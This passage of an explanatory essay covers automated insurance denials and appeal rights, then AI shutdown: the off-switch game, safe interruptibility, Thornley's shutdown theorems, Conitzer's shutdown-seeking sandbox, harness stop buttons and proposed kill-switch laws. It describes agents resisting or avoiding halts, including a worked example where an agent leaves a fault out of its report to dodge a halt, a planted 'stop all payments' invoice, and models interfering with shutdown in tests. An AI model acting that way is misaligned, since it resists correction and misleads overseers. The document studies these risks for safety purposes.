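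Cigna called it "incorrect" that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after patients are treated, so they can deny payment but not treatment.

Patients could appeal a PXDX refusal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect a deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, an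 amount few people would spend months disputing.

Patients suing Cigna over the system asked a California federal court on 30 October 2026 to let them proceed as a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

The suit over nH Predict concerns larger sums. UnitedHealth runs private Medicare plans, which cover mainly older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the nH Predict algorithm to project how long patients will stay in skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a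 year of care until he died. It also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and says that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is accurate, staff had a strong reason not to overrule the algorithm.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth disputes that the tool makes coverage decisions, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) leaves that question for later. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith, depend on plan documents that promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI Review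 Board oversaw it.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action. Under the order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. In August 2026 the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the attempt came more than a year too late.

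Better evidence on appeals comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), in which the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers received in June 2024. The table shows its results alongside the other available figures.

| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Status of the figures |
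|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PXDX | 5% | Not given | Company estimate |
| nH Predict | About 0.2% | About 90% | Allegation in the lawsuit |
| All private Medicare requests, 2023 | About 12% | More than 80% | Reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | Finding by HHS OIG |
| Those handled by naviHealth | Not given | 97% | Finding by HHS OIG |

HHS OIG's figures neither confirm nor refute the allegation about nH Predict, because they concern admission and Lokken's case concerned the end of a stay. Of every 100 refusals, 18 led to an appeal and about 17 of those succeeded. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this 95% success rate can't be applied to all refusals, and the figures don't show how many of the other 82 were wrong. HHS OIG concludes that insurers initially denied some people medically necessary care.

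Appeals that nearly always succeed may still give an insurer little reason to improve its first decision. Suppose it wrongly refuses a claim worth V, a share *a* of patients appeal, and a share *r* of the appeals succeed. Ignoring the cost of handling appeals, it keeps on average

V × (1 − a × r).

With the inspector general's rates (a = 0.18, r = 0.95), the insurer keeps 83% of the money. Wrongful refusals would become unprofitable only if the insurer also paid a penalty of nearly five times the claim for each successful appeal. The evidence here does not prove that insurers choose refusals this way, and regulators or dissatisfied customers may add costs that the formula leaves out. But a former Cigna executive, who had no part in developing PXDX, told ProPublica that from a cost perspective it would make sense to deny everything and see what came back on appeal.

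### When the law counts a person's involvement as real

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, the law itself must provide suitable safeguards.

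The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the article by having an employee click on every decision. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities (2018) therefore require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds would probably not meet that standard.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this requirement to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed the cases. The appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. An organisation that says its staff review automated decisions may therefore have to prove what they did, and an override log would be useful evidence.

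Organisations can also split a decision between them. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a German credit agency had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have owed her no explanation, and the lender might not have known how the score was calculated. The same reasoning might apply to an agent that recommends refusing a tenant or a borrower if staff nearly always follow its recommendations, but courts have yet to settle that.

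*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her personal data the company used and how. The company could not meet this requirement by giving her a complex formula, but it might do so by telling her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs her interest against the company's.

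Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones that assess credit or eligibility for public benefits. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human makes the final decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to have the decision changed.

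Both laws leave gaps. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so it probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's averaging, whereas Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data. Article 22 protects people, not companies, so the wholesaler's olive-oil supplier could use it if he were a sole trader but not if he ran a limited company. Even people who have a legal right may not use it if the result isn't worth the effort.

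### What makes an appeal usable

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes recommendations that address most of the obstacles in these cases. It recommends that agencies tell people in plain language that they use automation and how it works, offer a clear path to review, and publish their rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommends that the welfare agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly permits collection, and bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention. Tribunals, it adds, should publish such decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

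People need to know about a decision and the reasons for it before they can challenge it. But van Terheyden was given both, had medical training, and still needed seven months. Most people give up, probably because an appeal takes more time and trouble than the decision is worth to them. Shorter forms and free advice would help, as would deciding many similar claims together, which the plaintiffs suing Cigna and UnitedHealth are seeking.

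The burden of proof and the cost of waiting may matter more than either. A person who has lost her payslips can lose thousands of dollars if she has to disprove a debt, but she is safe without doing anything if the agency must prove the debt before it collects. Lokken's family had to pay for his care during their dispute with the insurer, so delay hurt them and saved the insurer money. Several obstacles were present at once in these cases, so their effects can't be separated. To measure each effect, an agency could, for example, randomly vary which letters include the calculation, or which debts it suspends during a review, and compare how many errors people get corrected.

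Robodebt also shows why individual corrections aren't enough. The averaging rule was the same for everyone, so a single successful appeal could have led the department to recheck every debt it had calculated that way. With an AI agent, it is harder to know which other decisions to recheck. The agent may refuse two people for different reasons, or treat the same case differently on another day. Some of its decisions may not look like decisions to the person affected, such as leaving her e-mail unanswered. But an agent can also read a file or ask for a missing document cheaply, which weakens the excuse that proper checks cost more than the claim is worth.

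Suppose the wholesaler's agent rejects a valid £600 invoice from a small olive grower because it can't find a delivery record. The harness should send her a message that names the missing record and gives the number of someone who can release the payment. That person should look for the record in the warehouse before asking the grower for proof, because she may have only a signed delivery note from a driver who has since left. If the firm doesn't settle the matter within, say, three working days, it could pay her and recover the money later if the payment turns out to be a mistake, since it can absorb a £600 loss more easily than she can. Paying first would be too risky if the supplier is unknown or the bank account has recently changed, so a person should confirm the details in those cases before the firm pays.

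If the grower is right, a technician should search the log for other invoices that the agent rejected for the same reason. The firm should pay the valid ones without waiting for those suppliers to complain.

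## Will an agent accept being stopped?

Suppose the technician finds that the agent has wrongly rejected forty invoices, and the manager wants to halt it while he fixes the fault. A forgotten sub-agent or a full queue could delay the halt. The agent could also obstruct the halt if its training or reasoning favours finishing the job over obeying her.

### Why a system with a goal might avoid a halt

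An agent can have a reason to avoid being halted even without a survival instinct, because a halt can keep it from reaching its goal. An agent that has to pay 300 invoices by Friday will pay fewer if someone halts it on Thursday, and a halt would interfere with nearly any other goal too. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses coauthor Stuart Russell's example of a robot on its way to get coffee, which has a reason to disable its off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Theorists say that such an agent "prefers" to stay on, meaning only that it ranks results in which it keeps running above those in which it doesn't.

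This argument needs more premises than it seems to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, one of which may be to respect people's wishes. Staying on would help it pay the invoices but go against the wishes of the people trying to stop it, so we can't predict what it will do without knowing how much weight it gives each goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) adds that the goal in a language model's prompt is only one of the things that shape its output, so an agent told to pay invoices may not pursue that goal above everything else.

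### When interruptions distort what a system learns

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which matters more to its owner. Half the time, rain catches the robot outside and someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The shutdowns were meant to keep the robot dry, but they also taught it to avoid the more important job.

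Whether this happens depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, but they calculate the second part differently:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot goes outside, it rains, and its owner shuts it down. The best next action would have been to carry in a box, so Q-learning still values the trip at about 1. Sarsa instead uses the shutdown that actually followed, which is worth 0. Over many trips, Sarsa's estimate settles at about 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting.

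Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if it eventually acts as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa gains it with a small change. After an interruption, modified Sarsa updates its estimate with an action drawn from the robot's own policy, not the one its owner imposed. Both results require the designers to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour. If they treat it as part of the environment, the distortion returns.

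The proofs also require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, and it can't learn what is outside if someone always stops it at the door. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the button work only with some probability, which rises towards 1 as training goes on. This means the button sometimes does nothing during training, which may be acceptable in a simulation but would be alarming in a real warehouse.

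They also show that even an idealised agent, one that could learn to act optimally in any computable and predictable environment, can be safely interruptible. So a highly capable agent won't necessarily resist being stopped. But they leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

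If the wholesaler's supplier retrained the agent on its past runs and scored each run by the number of invoices paid, the halted runs would score badly. Training would then favour whatever the agent did in runs that nobody halted, which might include making mistakes that are harder to notice. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the halted runs from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. If the manager mostly halts runs with foreign invoices, for example, deleting those runs would leave the agent with little practice on such invoices.

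### What an agent gains by asking first

In the off-switch game, an agent that has finished learning has to decide whether to let a person stop it. The agent is considering an action, which it can take at once or propose to the person, or it can switch itself off. If it proposes the action, it waits for the person to allow it or switch the agent off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the agent's only aim is to benefit the person, but that it isn't sure whether the action would do so.

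Suppose the wholesaler's agent has an invoice with no matching order. Paying it is worth +10 to the firm if the invoice is genuine and −20 if it is not, and the agent estimates a 0.6 chance that it is genuine. Paying without asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, while switching off is worth 0.

If the agent asks a manager who is always right, she approves the good payment and refuses the bad one, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she is wrong 20% of the time, she approves 80% of good payments and 20% of bad ones:

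0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2

If she approves everything, asking is worth −2, the same as paying without asking. The table repeats the calculation for an agent that is 90% sure.

| The agent's choice | 60% sure the payment is good | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without asking | −2 | 7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a manager who is always right | 6 | 9 |
| Ask one who is wrong 20% of the time | 3.2 | 6.8 |
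| Ask one who approves everything | −2 | 7 |

If the manager is a perfect judge, asking is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the agent is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The agent learns from the manager's refusal that the payment was bad. A shutdown caused by lightning would carry no information about the payment, so the agent would have no such reason to allow it.

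An imperfect judge is still worth asking if the agent is unsure enough. At 60% confidence, asking is the best choice as long as the manager is wrong less than about 43% of the time. At 90%, she has to be wrong less than about 18% of the time, so the agent prefers not to ask a manager who is wrong 20% of the time. Not asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

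In this model, an agent has no reason to defer to someone who approves everything. The unsure agent does better to switch off than to ask, and the confident agent gains nothing by asking, so even a slight delay would lead it to act alone. Real reviewers may not be much better. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and if they also refused 3% of harmless ones, the value of asking them would rise only from 7 to 7.002 for the confident agent. People stop checking when their checks can't change the outcome, and the agent then has no reason to ask them.

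In the original model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an overconfident agent is hard to correct, but an underconfident one is ineffective, and becomes more so as it has more actions to choose from. An agent that pauses to ask which approach its user wants, as Claude Code does, is useful only if it can also tell when it doesn't need to ask.

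### When the agent is wrong about what people want

The agent in the game calculates the value of asking from its own beliefs, which may be false. Suppose it is certain that the payment is worth +10, although the true chance is only 0.6. By its calculation, paying at once is worth 10 and asking the manager who errs 20% of the time is worth 8, so it pays without asking. The firm gets −2 on average, when asking would have given it 3.2. The agent's only aim was to benefit the firm, but it had no doubt about the point on which it needed correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of such errors in the agent's model to later work.

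They also acknowledge that, in their game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. If the agent could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. At the wholesaler, it might search the manager's old e-mails for similar payments instead of asking her.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extend the game to agents that learn from people's choices. They concede Garber and colleagues' point that the guarantees fail if the person and the agent hold different beliefs about the world. If the agent has read a supplier's e-mail and the manager hasn't, it may take her refusal to mean that she is badly informed.

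Benavoli and colleagues also see a problem in how developers collect data on human preferences. Developers usually show people two answers and require them to pick one, even if they can't rank the two. A person who can't rank them may choose differently on different days. Her judgment then looks unreliable to the agent, so it has less reason to defer to her. They would let people answer that neither is better.

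The off-switch game therefore supports the claim that an agent has a reason to let people stop it if it aims to benefit them, is appropriately uncertain about what would benefit them, and those people judge well. A firm can improve its own reviewers' judgement, but it has few ways to check whether an agent meets the first two conditions.

### Theorems about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from agents with goals of their own. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), he asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His results, as Thorstad and Benavoli and colleagues restate them, show how these requirements conflict:

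1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
2. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent that cares about the future may accept a cost now in order to influence the button later.

Suppose an uninterrupted run at the wholesaler is worth 300 to the agent and a halted one 100. The chance of a halt is 30% if the agent reports a fault and 10% if it keeps quiet. Reporting is then worth 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 100 = 240, and keeping quiet is worth 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 100 = 280. The agent therefore does better by leaving the fault out of its report, which makes a halt less likely without interfering with the stop button.

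The proof of the first result assumes, roughly, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and cares about interfering with the button only for its effects. Thorstad accepts most of this for the sake of argument but thinks the result leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes has another reason to comply.

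Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that agents would resist being stopped even when continuing would lead to a catastrophe. In such a case, an urgent request would be strong evidence for stopping. A routine pause at the wholesaler is weaker evidence, especially if the agent has seen the manager halt it by mistake before. His reply also relies on the agent respecting people's wishes, which is itself in dispute. Still, he is right that the theorem shows what follows from certain preferences, and that we need further evidence to know whether real agents have them.

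Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that training might well produce such preferences. They assumed that training settles what an agent does only in the situations it has met, and that every set of rewards consistent with the training is equally likely. Suppose a set of rewards makes shutting down the best choice in a new situation. If the reward for being off is swapped with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to, shutting down is no longer best for a patient enough agent. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of reward sets that favour shutting down.

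Thorstad replies that training does carry over to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues. It argues that knowing how an agent would behave under most possible values tells us little about how a particular agent will behave. Developers choose training data to produce certain values, so treating all possible values as equally likely gives a poor estimate of the result.

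### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Benavoli and colleagues note that Thornley's paper offered no definitive solution. Thornley later proposed that an agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer paying 60 invoices correctly in an hour to paying 50, but would have no preference between a one-hour run and a five-hour one, so it would have nothing to gain by preventing a halt.

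Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards this in small computer games, as Thorstad describes. Each agent moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the game last longer. The training rewarded it for collecting coins efficiently in whatever time it had, and for choosing short and long games equally often. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

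Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. Suppose the short game yields 1 coin and the long one 9. An ordinary agent learns to choose the long game and gets 9, while the neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 5. As the long game's yield rises, the loss grows without limit. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing the agent only with the best possible result for each game length, and they acknowledge that this differs from counting the coins it collects.

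How much this matters in practice probably depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If the wholesaler's staff decide when it starts and finishes, its lack of preference about the length of the run matters little. But if the agent can end its own run, it might stop after 60 of the 300 invoices, and someone would have to start it again. The games also don't show whether the training would work on a language model with a bank login.

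### Putting the stop order first, or making it the goal

Benavoli and colleagues give the stop order priority over everything else. Any finite reward for obeying can be too small to ensure this. If obeying is worth 100 points and each paid invoice is worth 1, the agent obeys with 50 invoices left but carries on with 150 left. An infinite reward doesn't work either, because infinity plus 1 is no smaller than infinity plus 300, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

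The proposed solution compares options in two stages, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. The agent first compares how well each option complies with the person's current instruction, and considers the invoices only to break a tie. Stopping ranks first if she says "stop", and continuing ranks first otherwise. The agent therefore has no reason to cause its own shutdown.

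The main weakness is that nobody has yet shown how to build this into a real agent, a problem Benavoli and colleagues leave to future work. A language model has no list of preferences in its code for an engineer to reorder, and they concede that such a ranking is hard to learn from examples. Strict priorities also work badly under uncertainty. In their example, a robot under an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive at all, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider "shut down when told" a clearer rule, provided that the surrounding system can reach a safe state. But an agent that ranked compliance above everything might spend all its time checking that it hadn't missed a stop order.

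Conitzer's stranger proposal is to build an AI whose primary goal is to shut itself down and whose secondary goal is to do useful work. The AI runs inside two nested *sandboxes* (closed-off computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, and a simple shutdown button sits just outside it. As long as the AI can't get out, it does useful work. If it becomes able to do something dangerous, such as gaining unrestricted access to the web, the same ability should let it escape the inner sandbox and switch itself off. One way to arrange this is to set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits.

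This failsafe deliberately breaks Thornley's rule that an agent shouldn't try to cause its own shutdown. Its advantage is that nobody has to notice the danger or be willing to give up the AI's benefits. But the designers have to foresee every dangerous ability and make it easier for the AI to reach the shutdown button than to do harm. Conitzer lists other ways the failsafe could fail. The AI might change the world to make its shutdown more certain, or a firm might strengthen the inner sandbox after each escape until the failsafe was useless. People might also come to depend on the AI before it finds the button and shuts down. In Bristol, where nobody can pay an invoice by hand any more, that would stop all the payments at once.

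### Why the stop belongs in the harness

Models have interfered with shutdown in artificial tests, but those tests don't show how often it would happen in real use. The formal results don't establish whether a deployed agent would accept being stopped either, because each depends on assumptions about the agent's goals and beliefs. A firm like the wholesaler can't check those assumptions, though it can check whether its harness stops sending payments.

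*Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown of the system and any sub-agents. A stop in the harness shuts the system down directly, so the manager doesn't have to know whether the model would have agreed, or whether its preferences changed with the latest update.

The harness can also keep an agent from obeying a stop order from someone not entitled to give one, such as a competitor who writes "stop all payments" on an invoice. The harness can accept a stop only from a staff login or a digitally signed message, and treat the same words in an e-mail as ordinary text. Orseau and Armstrong similarly intend their agents to be interruptible only in ways the designers specify. A strict check could delay a real emergency stop, so the harness might accept a pause from any logged-in member of staff but require a second check before it deletes queued payments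 or resumes the run.

The model's dispositions still matter because the harness controls only what passes through it, and a capable system might use a service that the stop doesn't reach. People also have to notice a problem before they can stop the agent, and an agent that leaves faults out of its reports can delay their noticing by hours without disobeying anyone. Researchers therefore want more from an agent than obedience. In a 2015 definition quoted by Thorstad, Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

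A cooperative agent also makes a halt less damaging. It can finish the current payment, list the ones the bank has accepted but not sent, and tell the manager which suppliers are expecting an e-mail. She should check the list against the bank's records, but that is quicker than compiling it herself.

The technician can test whether the stop depends on the model's cooperation by running a drill on the copied system. He replaces the model with a short program that ignores every request to stop and keeps trying to make payments. If the dummy bank still receives new payments after the clerk presses the button, the firm has been relying on the model to comply.

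## Who may stop a running system, and what does the law require?

Even a stop mechanism that doesn't depend on the model needs someone entitled to use it. The wholesaler's finance manager can halt her own agent because her firm runs the harness. She can't halt the underlying model, which runs on other companies' computers and serves many other customers. The model's developer can halt it. In June 2026, a US government order led one developer to withdraw two models from everyone.

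Perez, a law professor, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem, when much of the difficulty lies in deciding who may use the switch and when. He asks four questions about any stop:

- What can people halt, at which point, and with what side effects?
- Who may order the halt, and over whose objection?
- What evidence justifies it?
- Whose knowledge counts when people order, check or contest it?

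These questions are simple for an escalator, because anyone can see that a person is trapped and press the stop button. They are harder for an AI agent, because the developer, the firm using it and the cloud provider share control, and each knows only part of what has happened.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez found that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used a May 2026 copy, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set 80 aside to develop his categories, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the rest. The 1,213 are those in which AI was central to the harm. For each, the models recorded whether an automatic cut-off, a company, a platform or cloud provider, a court or a government agency had stopped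 the system.

Where a stop had been possible but nobody had provided for one, legal or institutional authority was missing more often than technical means. The cases lacking authority included deepfakes and biased risk scores, while those lacking technical means included vehicles and robots. Even so, stops were more common among the more autonomous systems, perhaps because a car that hits someone attracts attention faster than a biased score does. These findings may not apply to an agent that pays invoices, because Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agentic, and agentic incidents were rare overall.

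The 80% figure is more reliable than the breakdown of what was missing. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez reports Cohen's kappa values of 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 means coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. Those values imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% and 41% of incidents. Perez registered his rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the whole set, but after reviewing the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents.

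The database also covers only harms that became public. If a firm stops its agent before anyone gets hurt, the episode rarely makes the news, so the true share of faulty systems that somebody stops is probably higher than 20%.

### What can people halt?

If the wholesaler's agent goes wrong, the manager can stop the harness, the developer can close the wholesaler's account or switch the model off for everyone, and a cloud provider can cut off the computers that run the model. These actions have very different side effects. Switching the model off would halt thousands of agents that were working properly and would not remove the payments already in the wholesaler's own queue.

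In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models it had built from users' photographs without proper consent. Perez points out that an outsider can't readily confirm such a deletion, because a model's files are quick to copy. The order relied on the company's sworn statement.

Some laws therefore require developers to build in a way to stop their systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, such as those used for recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 14(4)(e), they must also be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or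 a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, an agent that only pays suppliers probably won't count as high-risk, so a wholesaler that wants a stop button will have to ask for one.

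Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would cover companies that offer others AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, if they took in at least $500 million from those systems the year before. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

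Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving its users to an earlier version. These forms of narrowing would often be enough. If criminals were using a model to break into computers, the developer could disable its hacking abilities without interrupting its work on the wholesaler's invoices.

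### Who may order a halt?

Older industries differ on who may stop a machine, depending on how dangerous it is to stop. Anyone may stop an escalator, but Washington's transit authority did not publicise the stop buttons at first, because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it. Boston's authority ran a campaign about the buttons after a fatal escalator accident there in February 2026. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes. This is a single case, but it suggests that people need to know they are allowed to press the button.

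Halting an oil refinery abruptly can cause an explosion, so only trained staff may order a halt. After a refinery fire in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The clerk in Bristol can also recommend a halt, but the director who must approve it isn't watching the payments.

The EU AI Act gives the decision to stop a system to the organisation using it, which the Act calls the *deployer*. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the national authority.

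Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, on what evidence, or when use may resume. The objection is a little too harsh, because Article 79 also lets national authorities require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. But neither article specifies whether a nurse on night duty may switch off a hospital's triage system or has to call a manager first. The hospital has to decide that itself, ideally before it starts using the system.

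The United States has no federal law that gives anyone a specific power to halt a running AI system. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of advanced AI and agents, but doesn't name anyone who may order a halt. Hugging Face detected and halted the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents. It needed no special authority to defend its own computers, but it had no power over the agents.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a company to restrict or shut down a system. The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If its model brings in more than that,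 or over $7.3 billion a year, the company might lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying, although the government could also go to court.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. The bill's chances may then improve, since he will join the House leadership and his party won both chambers in the November elections. The states may move faster than Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

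On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that, under the proposals, state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut them down. Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that independent specialists would regularly test the shutdown procedures, which companies would have to plan with their cloud providers. The panel concedes that models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable.

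These are recommendations, and legislators could propose bills based on them no earlier than 7 December. Congress might also limit what California can do. As introduced, another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

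### What evidence is enough?

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would first have to determine that a *covered incident* had occurred. This could be any of the following:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage
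- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions without permission

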